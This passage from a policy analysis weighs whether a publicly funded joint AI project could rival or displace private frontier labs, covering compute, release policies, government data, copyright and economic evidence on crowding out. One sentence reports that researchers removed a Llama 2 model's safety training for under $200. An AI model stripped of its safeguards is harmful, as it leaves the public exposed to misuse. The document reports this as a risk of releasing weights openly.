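A joint project could pay people to rate answers. Meta collected more than a million comparisons from paid raters for Llama 2 in 2023, before it launched its own AI assistant. Experts cost more but can judge harder work. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models, said in October 2025 that it was paying them over $1.5 million a day. That comes to about $550 million a year, or 1% of OpenAI's compute bill for 2026. OpenAI was one of Mercor's customers, so feedback from its hundreds of millions of users was not enough for it.

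AI models can do some of the rating themselves. Google researchers found in 2023 that people preferred summaries from a model trained on AI ratings to those from a model without such training 71% of the time. The figure was 73% for a model trained on human ratings. Tasks with a checkable answer don't need raters. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics and coding problems that a program could mark, and its score on an American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. Labs also generate synthetic data, such as imaginary office tasks for agents to practise on.

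Substitutes for customers work less well for finding out what people want. A project can ask testers to use its model as a tax adviser, but only if it has already thought of that use. It could learn a good deal by hiring 10,000 people to use the model in their ordinary jobs. If each did this for 500 hours a year at $50 an hour, the annual cost would be $250 million.

### Labs with few customers or none

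Two Chinese labs came close to the frontier before they had much to sell. Epoch AI compared their accounts with press reports on Anthropic:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
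| Research share of compute | 60% | 79% | 95% |

Zhipu spent almost seven times its revenue on research compute, and investors covered the difference. But a lab that is behind, like Zhipu, can get some of the benefit of a leading lab's user feedback by training on its model's answers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude. A public project that led the field could not make up for a lack of customers this way, because there would be no lab ahead of it to copy.

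OpenAI's GPT-4 is better evidence that a leader can manage without much revenue. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was the best publicly available model when it came out in March 2023. The company reportedly took in only $28 million in 2022, according to You and Bye. Microsoft paid for most of the compute. But OpenAI did have some feedback from developers, who had been using GPT-3 for two years, and training a frontier model cost far less then.

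DeepMind sold nothing to biologists before it built AlphaFold 2, but it could check its predictions against protein structures measured in laboratories. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is trying to build general AI the same way, and planned to sell nothing until it reached superintelligence. It has raised about $3 billion. Sutskever argued in November 2025 that its research compute was closer to its rivals' than the totals suggest, because they use so much of theirs for inference. By the end of 2025, the company had not released a model that outsiders could judge.

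### How far all-research compute would go

A project with no customers can match the research of a lab with 1/s times as much compute, where s is the share of its compute the lab uses for research. The formula for compute leads converts this advantage into months, assuming the rival's compute grows fourfold a year.

| Split used | Research share | Size of lab the project equals | Worth in months |
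|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 70% | 1.4 times its own | 3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | 2 times | 6 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 1.7 times | 4.4 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over 67% | up to 1.5 times | up to 3.5 |
| Forecast for a leading lab in 2027 | about 80% | 1.25 times | 2 |

The 2024 split comes from estimates by Denain and Wu and Epoch AI, and the latest Anthropic split comes from Downing. The forecast is from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which predicted that a leading lab would use a growing share of its compute to automate its own research.

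The European plan's chips equal about 900,000 H100s. OpenAI used half its chips for research in 2025. If the project used all of its chips for research, it would match a lab that had 1.8 million and divided them as OpenAI did. That is slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but OpenAI probably has about 7 million now. If it still uses half for research, the project would need 3.5 million to match it, nearly four times as many as planned. All seven EU gigafactories together might provide that many by mid-2028, which would be 18 months too late.

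Giving up customers also frees less compute than their money could buy. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers and had $16.3 billion of revenue. The revenue was enough to cover its entire research and development bill, which R&D World puts at $9.74 billion. Some of the revenue came from models that Amazon and other cloud companies ran on their own chips. Epoch AI estimated that including such chips would have added about 25% to Anthropic's compute in 2025. Even with that adjustment, each dollar of serving compute brought in about three dollars of revenue. A less successful seller would earn less. MiniMax, for example, earned about $1.40 for each dollar it spent on serving compute.

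Serving customers is also becoming more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

A project that could spend its earnings on more chips would usually do more research if it sold access to its models. Refusing customers makes more sense if no more chips are available or the project can't keep its earnings. US federal agencies normally have to pay their receipts into the Treasury unless Congress lets them keep the money, so a project run by a federal agency would need permission from Congress before it could spend sales revenue on compute.

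### Four release policies

| Policy | Income from sales | User feedback | Compute left for research | Pressure on private labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | None | Paid testers | All | None on their sales |
| Government use only | Little or none | Public employees | Most | Loss of some public contracts |
| Paid access | Grows with use | Customers, if they agree | Perhaps half to two thirds | Loss of customers |
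| Free release of the weights | None | Public tests and reports, but few logs | All | Lower prices |

If the project did not release its models, it would get its full research gain and best protect them from misuse, but the labs would keep all their customers.

Government use would give the project a varied group of users. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and was meant for about 3 million staff. But replacing private models there would hardly hurt the labs. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four of them contracts worth up to $200 million each, about what Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered their products to federal agencies for $1.

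Paid access is the only one of the four policies that gives the project both loops. The project would have to compete for large customers, because about 250 of them each spend more than $10 million a year with Anthropic. It would also need salespeople, technical support and reliable service, and governments would have to accept that paying customers sometimes get chips that researchers want.

### How free release could undercut the labs

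When a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can run it. These companies compete, so the price of using the model falls towards the cost of the chips and electricity. A private lab has to charge more than that to pay for research, and customers will pay extra only if its model is better or its product more useful.

The effect on private labs' revenue could be large. In Menlo's survey, open models cost less than a fifth as much per token as closed ones. If Anthropic had cut its prices to match in the third quarter, its revenue at the same usage would have fallen from $17 billion to about $3.2 billion. It probably spent about that much on serving customers, so sales would have paid for almost no research. Usage would probably rise at lower prices, but so would serving costs. Some labs might stop training and build products on the free model instead, which would count as displacement.

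Chinese AI firms have already had to compete with a free model. In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, an open-weight model, and also offered it as a service at a very low price. Within weeks Alibaba had cut the price of one model by 97% and Baidu had made two of its models free. China's six leading AI firms have kept training models even though, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, they now earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Free models explain only part of that gap, because Chinese companies also tend to pay less for software.

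American labs have grown fast despite competition from free models. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all gave models away in 2024 and 2025, yet the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Prices show signs of pressure this year. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is only 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and some of the pressure probably came from OpenAI's price cuts rather than free models.

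These open models were months behind the best, but a joint project might give away a model as good as the best. It would have to keep releasing models that good, because a private lab could charge extra again as soon as it released something better. Hyperscalers would also benefit by selling the computing power to run the free model. Amazon, itself a hyperscaler, released its own open model, Ergo, this month.

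### Security and subsidy rules

Free release conflicts with most of the security reasons for a joint project. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Rivals in China and elsewhere would get the project's best model on the day of release and could improve on it, so the project would give up its lead. It could release only older models, but private labs would keep the premium that customers pay for the best ones.

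If the project instead kept the weights secret and offered a free service, serving as many customers as Anthropic does would cost up to $13 billion a year in compute, more than the European plan's yearly budget. A free service would attract even more customers. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, so the project would soon have to ration access.

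Whether subsidy rules apply depends on what the project offers. EU law generally forbids member states from distorting competition by subsidising an organisation that sells goods or services, unless the European Commission approves the aid or an exemption applies. Independent research with openly shared results usually doesn't count as economic activity, so publishing weights could be easier to defend than selling access below cost. A free service for businesses would be more open to challenge than publishing weights, because an organisation can be active in a market without making a profit. Public research facilities can also do some commercial work, normally up to 20% of their yearly capacity, without bringing their whole budget under these rules.

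A US-led project would face fewer restrictions at home, but European rivals could still complain if it sold cheaply in Europe. Since 2023 the European Commission has been able to investigate companies if their subsidies from non-EU governments distort the EU market, and order them to change their behaviour. World Trade Organization rules offer less protection to private labs, because the main agreement on subsidies covers goods, and access to an AI model is usually a service.

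## Would data held by governments give it an advantage?

Government data would probably help a joint project build better models for medicine and some sciences. It would help much less with a general-purpose model, because frontier labs already train on far more text than most public archives contain. Governments also already share much of their data with those labs. A law could, however, let the project train on copyrighted works that private labs have to pay for.

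### What governments hold

National health services keep patient records, and tax offices have records of what nearly everyone earns. Intelligence agencies hold intercepted messages and satellite images that few outsiders may see. National laboratories have results from decades of experiments, including failed ones that nobody published. Weather services and space agencies keep long series of measurements. Many national libraries receive a copy of everything published in their country under "legal deposit" rules.

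The order that launched the Genesis Mission describes US federal scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection (Federal Register, 2025). An earlier White House plan called this kind of data a "national strategic asset" (Hendrix, 2025).

The leading American labs don't publish the size of their training sets, but Alibaba reports that it trained Qwen3, an open-weight model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. The best comparison for libraries is Norway, where the National Library has digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85% of newspapers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) counted 26 billion words in the copyrighted books and newspapers, or roughly 40 billion tokens.

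*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) turned the diagnoses, prescriptions and test results of 118 million patients into 151 billion tokens, about 1,300 per patient. At that rate, the health records of all 450 million people in the European Union would come to about 580 billion tokens.

| Collection | Tokens | Share of Qwen3's training set |
|---|---|---|
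| Copyrighted Norwegian books and newspapers | 40 billion | 0.1% |
| Coded medical histories of 118 million patients | 151 billion | 0.4% |
| The same for everyone in the EU | 580 billion | 1.6% |
| 40 million library books | 2–10 trillion | 6–27% |

The range in the last row is wide because books vary in length. The Norwegian books average about 37,000 words, while nearly a million old books that Harvard's library released in 2025 average almost 250,000 tokens. A collection of 40 million books would noticeably enlarge a frontier training set, but Google had scanned that many by 2019.

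Coded histories also leave out most of what doctors write. For an earlier model, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, used 4.1 billion words of notes on 387,000 hospital patients. If everyone in the EU had notes that long, they would come to about 6 trillion tokens. Most people's notes are much shorter, and doctors often copy old notes into new ones.

Even with the highest estimates for both books and medical notes, a project would add only about 16 trillion tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 gives a rough idea of what that is worth. It fitted a formula for a language model's prediction error, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

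error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Raising D from 36 to 52 trillion cuts the last term by about 10%. But that term is already small for a model with a trillion parameters, so the total error falls by only about a third of 1%. Unusually good data could have a larger benefit, because the formula treats all text as equally useful and was fitted to much smaller models.

Scientific archives look much bigger when measured in bytes. Qwen3's training set would take up 144 terabytes at about four bytes per token. NASA has more than 150 petabytes (Brown, 2026, *NASA has quietly accumulated more than 150 petabytes of data*), about 1,000 times as much. CERN stores about an exabyte of measurements from its Large Hadron Collider, about 7,000 times as much. But these are mostly images and detector readings. They could teach a model a lot about storms or particles but very little about writing software,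 which brings the labs much of their revenue.

### Would it make a general model more capable?

The Norwegian library collection is one of the few that researchers have tested directly. De la Rosa and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, some with the copyrighted books and newspapers and some without, and compared them on 28 Norwegian-language tasks. Adding the copyrighted material improved the average result by 6.7% when they trained from scratch, but made very little difference when they started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English text.

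They suggest that Mistral 7B had already learned from so much text that more made little difference, or that it had already seen similar material. A joint project would be in much the same position, since it would train on the public web as well as on government archives. The type of text also mattered. Adding only fiction made the model trained from scratch 1.4% worse on average, though its writing became more varied.

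Some government data might be more useful per token for training than library books. Private AI labs pay specialists well to write out how they solve hard problems, and national laboratories and intelligence agencies have files full of such work. Nobody has published a test of whether training on these files makes a model better at reasoning in general.

### Would it make a specialised model better?

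In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on data that was about half financial documents from its archives. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, correctly answered 76% of questions in a test about company reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT.

Medical question-answering shows much the same pattern. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and the best specialised model 25.6%. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. It warns that this doesn't prove medical training useless, because the models also differed in size and age. However, specialised models can be much cheaper. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*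 reports that the most expensive model in its comparison had 500 times the computing cost of Google's small MedGemma model.

Exclusive records help more when the task is to predict what will happen to particular patients. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the Lang1 models on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone's records and 627 billion tokens from the internet. They tested Lang1 and general models on five tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days or an insurer would refuse a claim. Without further training on these tasks, both general and specialised models did poorly on four of the five. With that training, a Lang1 model with a billion parameters scored 3.6–6.8% higher than general models up to 70 times its size that had received the same training.

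Waxler and colleagues used only coded records. Their largest model, with a billion parameters, generally matched or beat single-purpose models across 78 tasks, though it did worse at predicting outcomes for patients with high cholesterol. Its accuracy kept improving with more data and compute, which is encouraging for a project that could collect records from whole countries. But Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, places such models roughly between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in maturity and does not consider them ready for clinical use.

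A hospital can also let a general model read its records without training the model on them. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, which can't send patient data outside, runs the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on a single machine in its closed network. The model reads hospital documents and answers questions that involve counting or filtering across several of them. The next step is to connect it to patient records.

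Specialised models also become outdated quickly. *Building Models of Neurological Language* (2025) describes how a team gave up on its own neurology model because it expected outside progress to erase the advantage before the model was ready. A joint project could retrain more often than a hospital team and might then win contracts to predict admissions or plan treatment. But a private lab that earns most of its money from programmers could survive without those contracts.

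### Consent, secrecy and borders

EU data protection law treats health information as especially sensitive and limits its use to the purposes for which an organisation collected it. The law makes exceptions for research, but these require safeguards, and a general-purpose commercial model would not easily qualify for the exceptions.

In June 2025, England's health service paused work on Foresight, an AI model that predicts future illnesses, after family doctors' organisations complained that nobody had told them about it. Researchers had been training the model on records of 57 million people, with names and other identifying details removed. The service had approved the data for research on COVID-19.

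Removing names from medical records may not protect patients' privacy, because a model can memorise other details from its training data. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) warned against releasing models trained on clinical records without first measuring how much they leak. A joint project that planned to publish its weights would have to prevent such leaks or leave the records out.

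Pooling records across countries adds practical problems. Waxler and colleagues could combine data from 310 health systems because all used software from one company, Epic. A European project would have to reconcile records from many software suppliers, in many languages and coding systems. *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) cautions that a model trained at one institution can do much worse elsewhere, and that researchers have no standard way to test for this. Lang1 did transfer to another health system, though only one.

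The European Health Data Space, an EU law adopted in 2025, should make health records easier to share. From 2029, researchers will be able to apply to use records from across the EU in secure computing environments, and training AI for health care is an accepted purpose. Patients can opt out. Companies can apply too, so the law would help a joint project but wouldn't give it exclusive access.

Secret data comes with other restrictions. The Pentagon is discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified material, according to The Decoder. It would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearances. Engadget reports in *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* that training would take place in a data centre approved for classified work. A model trained this way could reveal secrets to its users, so a joint project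 could hardly sell it to the public. The United States also forbids sharing much of its intelligence with foreigners, including allies in a US-led project.

### Permission to use copyrighted works

Governments could give a joint project free use of books and newspapers while private labs had to pay for them. The EU already has a mild form of this privilege. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, unless the owner objects. Research organisations can do so for scientific research even if the owner objects. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied the research exception to LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a huge set of links to images for training AI.

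A non-profit joint project might qualify, but it could lose that status if companies controlled it and got preferential access to its results. This could be a problem for the Centre for Future Generations' plan, in which companies co-fund the research and bring it to market.

In the United States, copyright owners can't get a court order to stop the federal government, or a contractor acting with its consent, from using their work. They can only claim compensation, with a usual minimum of $750 per work. A US-led project could therefore use a million books without permission for perhaps $750 million, if courts accepted that it was acting for the US government.

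The privilege would be worth less than it sounds, because American labs may already be able to use many of these works. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought and scanned, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Licences are also affordable. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years. At that price, a million books would cost $5 billion, less than a month of Anthropic's revenue. The privilege would matter more if courts or legislatures required labs to have licences and owners refused to sell them.

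Authors and publishers would resist a law that let a public competitor use their work for free. In Norway, rights-holders agreed to the library experiment, but some changed their position after seeing the results. De la Rosa and colleagues had to remove about a billion words of newspaper text before they could release any models. The new models, trained without that text, performed about as well.

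### Would the data stay exclusive?

Governments often publish their most useful scientific data, so private labs can use it too. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather model, on 39 years of public data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European states fund jointly. GraphCast beat the centre's own main forecast on 90% of the measures tested. The centre did not begin running its own AI model until 2025.

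CERN, the physics laboratory that gave "CERN for AI" its name, has also turned to a private company. In October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with Mistral to build a "Large Physics Model" that would replace a chain of specialised programs, identifying particles, flagging unexpected signals and helping to design detectors. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) noted that the partners gave no budget or timeline. The model will learn from billions of simulated collisions, so CERN's exabyte of real measurements is less of an advantage than it might seem. Much of the simulation software is open source, and a lab with enough compute could generate similar data.

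The Genesis Mission also brings private labs into government research. Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI are to help train models on proprietary federal data, according to *White House Orders AI for Science*. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 companies have committed AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Large research teams had to include a private partner to apply for one $293 million funding round. If the government reserved its data for a joint project, it would risk losing some of this help.

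Health services can become customers of private labs and use contracts to keep more control of their data. PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI* reports that Sheba, a large Israeli hospital, is working with OpenAI on tools that reflect how its own doctors practise, but that OpenAI will not train its models on the hospital's data.

Governments can also shut a company out entirely. After Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. By September 2026, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the classified work it ran on Anthropic's models to those of other private labs, including OpenAI and xAI (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said relying on one model had been a mistake because its developer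 might fall behind. The same concern would make it hard for a government to reserve its classified data for a joint project unless the project's models kept up with the private labs'.

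## Do large public research programmes displace private research or stimulate it?

Most evidence suggests that public research programmes leave private research unchanged or increase it slightly. That is discouraging for a joint project meant to displace private labs. But nearly all the programmes economists have studied either paid companies to do research or did research that companies avoided. A public body that made the same product as private labs could have a different effect, especially if it gave the product away.

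Economists say public spending "crowds out" private research when it leads companies to do less research, and "crowds in" private research when it leads them to do more.

### How public money changes what companies do

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed about 35 years of studies on the question. They start from a simple model in which a company ranks its possible research projects by expected return and funds them in that order until the next project would earn less than the cost of capital. Public research can change the expected returns, the cost of capital or both.

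A large public research programme can crowd out private research by raising the price of scarce researchers and equipment, which makes private projects less profitable. It may also fund work that a company would have paid for anyway, so that public money replaces the company's own spending. Companies without a government contract may invest less if they expect the contractors to reach the market first, or the government to share the results with new competitors. If a joint AI project displaced private labs, it would do so mostly by lowering their expected profits.

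Public research can also make private projects more profitable. Companies can build on published results and hire people the programme trained. Government contracts can pay for equipment and research teams that a company then uses for its own projects. They are also a sign that the government will buy the finished product, which gives companies a reason to invest early. A public grant may reassure investors in a small company.

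These effects happen at the same time, so theory alone can't predict whether private research will rise or fall.

### What past estimates would mean for the labs

Of the 33 results that David and colleagues compared, 11 showed that public research replaced private research on balance. The share depended heavily on whether researchers studied individual companies or whole industries and countries.

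| Results showing net replacement | US data | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or parts of companies | 7 of 12 | 2 of 7 |
| Industries or whole economies | 2 of 9 | 0 of 5 |

The industry and national studies probably overestimate crowding in. Governments and companies both spend more on promising fields, so their budgets can rise together even if neither affects the other. Public money can also push up researchers' salaries, so that companies spend more on research without doing more of it.

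Comparisons between companies can mislead too. In 1984 the economist Frank Lichtenberg found that American companies with more federal research money also tended to spend more of their own. But when he followed the same companies over time, their own spending fell as federal funding rose. The companies that won contracts had already been more interested in research.

Estimates of how one dollar of public research funding changes private research spending range from a loss of about a dollar to a gain of about a dollar. Scott Wallsten found that US research grants to small businesses replaced private spending almost dollar for dollar, though he had spending data on only 81 publicly traded companies. Lichtenberg's industry data showed a loss of 8 cents per federal dollar. David Levy and Nestor Terleckyj found a gain of 27 cents per dollar of US government contracts between 1949 and 1981, and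 Martin Robson found a gain of about a dollar for basic research, which aims at general knowledge rather than a product. Studies since 2000 have more often found that public funding increases private research.

The table applies these estimates to the European plan by Juijn and colleagues, which would cost about $12 billion a year, and to a project that spent as much as OpenAI does on compute.

| Private change per public dollar | $12 billion a year | $50 billion a year |
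|---|---|---|
| Loss of $1.00 | −$12 billion | −$50 billion |
| Loss of $0.08 | −$1 billion | −$4 billion |
| Gain of $0.27 | +$3 billion | +$14 billion |
| Gain of $1.00 | +$12 billion | +$50 billion |

The five leading labs' compute probably costs up to $200 billion in 2026. Even under the most pessimistic estimate, in which each public dollar displaces a private dollar, the European plan would reduce that spending by 6% and the larger project by a quarter. A project would have to spend as much as all five labs together to replace them. This is a rough guide, because the estimates come from fairly small changes in companies' budgets. If a joint project took a lab's best customers, the lab's investors might withdraw suddenly rather than cut their funding in proportion to public spending.

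### Higher salaries and more expensive chips

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used a large household survey to study how US government research spending affected scientists' pay. Salaries make up most research spending, and training a new scientist takes years, so when the government funds more research, much of the money goes into higher pay for existing scientists.

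The data covered 1968 to 1994, when much federal research money went to defence. Pay rose most for physicists and aeronautical engineers. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise. Goolsbee concluded that earlier estimates of what research funding achieves could be 30–50% too high. Companies without federal money also had to pay more. A computer manufacturer, for example, had to match the salaries of electrical engineers working on defence projects.

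Salaries matter less at a frontier lab because it spends much more on chips than on researchers. Suppose a lab spends $25 billion a year on research compute and $5 billion on researchers. If a public project drove up salaries by 20%, the same research would cost the lab $1 billion more, or about 3%. A 20% rise in chip prices would add $5 billion, or 17%.

Higher chip prices might not stop the labs from expanding. The labs kept expanding this year as chip rental prices rose, because their revenue was growing and investors were still willing to fund them. The joint project would also have to pay the higher prices unless it had ordered its chips earlier or a government held prices down.

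An employer may still keep competitors out by hiring the scarce researchers they need. *Defensive Hiring* reports that, across 281 American industries, fewer new firms appeared where established companies spent more on research. The pattern was stronger in industries where the supply of researchers responded less to pay. This is a correlation, but it fits that explanation. In frontier AI, the private labs are the established employers, so a new public project would be more likely to suffer from such hiring than to benefit.

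### Defence research and the Second World War

Governments tend to fund industries that are already doing well, which can make public funding look more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and international tensions than on an industry's commercial prospects. They compared industries across rich countries over time, and separately followed companies in France.

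The study found that a 10% increase in government research funding for an industry or company led to a roughly 5% increase in privately funded research. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries. If AI followed the same pattern, a middle-power project might lead American labs to do more research.

The size of the effect can't be applied to frontier AI, however. Governments fund so little frontier training that even a small project would raise public spending by an enormous percentage. Much of the defence money also went to the companies whose private research Moretti and colleagues measured, whereas a private lab that received nothing from a joint project would have less reason to expand.

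The American research effort in the Second World War was much larger relative to private research. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid companies and universities to work on radar, medicines, atomic fission and dozens of other problems. In a 2023 study, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced the inventions it funded. Places where OSRD had supported more work in a technology produced more patents in it after the war, and the effect lasted until at least the 1970s. These places also gained new high-technology companies and jobs.

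OSRD closed after the war, so the people and knowledge it had supported were available to private industry. A joint project that trained hundreds of researchers and then lost funding could benefit the labs in the same way. But in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat caution against applying the wartime experience too widely. During the war, the government was the main customer for much of this technology, and the companies doing the work were not trying to beat it to market.

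### What the space race did for other companies

The American space programme resembled a joint AI project in its size and its single, difficult goal. Private contractors employed most of the roughly 400,000 people who worked for NASA at the programme's peak. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) studied how the programme's spending affected manufacturing in large urban counties between 1947 and 1992.

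NASA chose companies that were already good at the work, so Kantor and Whalley could not simply compare contractors with other companies. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet spacecraft to list the technologies needed for space travel, then searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties had already been working on them. They compared how those industries and others grew before and after the space race began.

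In the published version of the study, the space industries in these counties grew 35–50% more than others. But Kantor told the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the benefits didn't reach other industries in the same county or neighbouring counties. Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60–80 cents for government spending in general (Florida State University, 2026). The companies got bigger but not noticeably more productive. Kantor thinks this is because NASA mostly combined and sped up existing technologies rather than producing new basic knowledge.

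The study measured output, not private research, and left out NASA's own laboratories and the universities it funded. It still suggests what might happen if governments hired one frontier lab to build a model in secret. That lab would probably grow considerably, but other labs would learn little from it. Secrecy would therefore help the project displace private research, but it would also reduce the wider benefits that governments often use to justify research spending.

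### How open research helps companies

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023, revised December 2025), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the whole American economy from 1948 to 2021. They reviewed every significant change in research funding at five federal agencies, picked out those that were largely unexpected and had little to do with the state of the economy, and tracked what happened over the 15 years after each one.

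Extra funding for non-defence research led to more patents, more doctorates in science and engineering, and more working researchers, but only a small rise in private research spending. After increases in defence research, private research rose more at first, but the gain later reversed.

The larger benefit was in productivity, meaning how much businesses produce with a given amount of labour and equipment. When new funding outside defence increased the accumulated stock of government research by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that an extra dollar of this stock adds between $1.40 and $2.10 to output each year. They found little sign of lasting productivity gains from defence research, much of which is secret and which includes more product development and less basic research.

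These gains took 8 to 15 years to become clear. In the drug industry, Andrew Toole found that companies increased their own research six to eight years after public basic research had grown. A 1% larger stock of public research led to about 0.5% more private research. AI labs would probably react much sooner, since competitors have copied major new methods within months of their release. Apart from timing, older estimates may still be a fair guide, because Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato (2026) found that the effect of public research on output had stayed broadly similar over time.

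A public project that published its research could make private labs stronger even if they then spent less on their own. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that American chipmakers in a research consortium partly funded by the government cut their own research spending, apparently because they no longer had to duplicate one another's work. This would look like crowding out in the statistics, but the companies had more knowledge for less money.

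The same could happen if a joint AI project published its experiments. If its results saved OpenAI a tenth of its research compute, that would free about $2.5 billion a year for other experiments, assuming that half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute bill still goes on research. The European Future AI Initiative would help the labs in this way. People it trained could also take better-paid jobs at the labs.

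### When the public product competes with private ones

None of these studies measured what happens to private research when a public body sells or gives away the same product. Health insurance provides some evidence. Between 1987 and 1992, the United States offered Medicaid, its public insurance for people on low incomes, to many more children and pregnant women. The economists David Cutler and Jonathan Gruber estimated that the number of people with private insurance fell by about one for every two who joined Medicaid. Other estimates vary widely. Private insurers kept the customers who didn't qualify for Medicaid, whereas anyone could use a freely released AI model.

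Research also differs from insurance because a competitor can learn from the product. A private lab would lose sales to a free public model, but it could save on research by studying the model, training on its answers or building its next product on it.

### Which conditions for crowding out hold in 2026?

David and colleagues describe a model in which public research is more likely to displace private research if the public programme uses a large share of the available researchers and equipment, and if the supply of researchers barely responds to higher pay. Displacement is also more likely when governments use contracts for specified work rather than grants, and when companies quickly run out of worthwhile projects.

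The public share of frontier AI research is tiny. *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks* (Pethokoukis, 2025) reports that during the space race, the US government spent about 2% of national output on research and business spent about 1%. The proportions have since reversed. A European project with $12 billion a year would have little effect on the labs' costs, but a US-led project that took half of all new chips would certainly affect them.

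The supply of chips is close to fixed for the next year or two, though the labs could outbid smaller buyers for whatever the project left. After that, chipmakers can expand their factories, and the project's orders might lead to more chips for private labs. The project would also pay hyperscalers for data centres, and some of those companies own shares in frontier labs.

Experienced frontier researchers are also scarce, and nobody can train many of them in a year. This scarcity matters less as AI agents take over more of the work, because a lab that lost researchers could replace part of their work by buying more compute to run agents.

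A US-led project that contracted an existing lab would probably crowd out some private spending. If governments paid for a training run that the lab had already planned, the lab could save its own money or spend it elsewhere. MacAskill's proposal reduces this problem by paying for much larger runs than the lab would have planned. Labs would also probably put most of any savings back into research, since they show no sign of running out of projects. OpenAI's compute bill, for example, has tripled in a year.

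A joint project that sold a general-purpose model to programmers and businesses would offer the same product as the private labs and compete with them directly. The European Future AI Initiative's work is slower and more exploratory, so it is more likely to stimulate private research than replace it.

The labs would face the most pressure if a public project gave away a model as good as the best private ones, but no government has committed to this. If Anthropic had charged open-model prices in the third quarter of 2026, it would have lost almost $14 billion in revenue. Its research compute cost roughly $6.5 billion that quarter, if it still used two thirds of its compute for research. Even if the free model had let Anthropic stop all that research, the savings would have covered less than half of the lost revenue.

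## Have publicly backed projects displaced private competitors before?

Public money has helped push private competitors out of a market at least twice. European state loans kept Airbus going long enough to help drive McDonnell Douglas out of airliners over 27 years. The Human Genome Project gave genome data away, which undermined a company's plan to sell it over about seven years. NASA's Space Launch System and the language models that public bodies have built so far have not displaced any private competitors.

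### Airbus and the American aircraft makers

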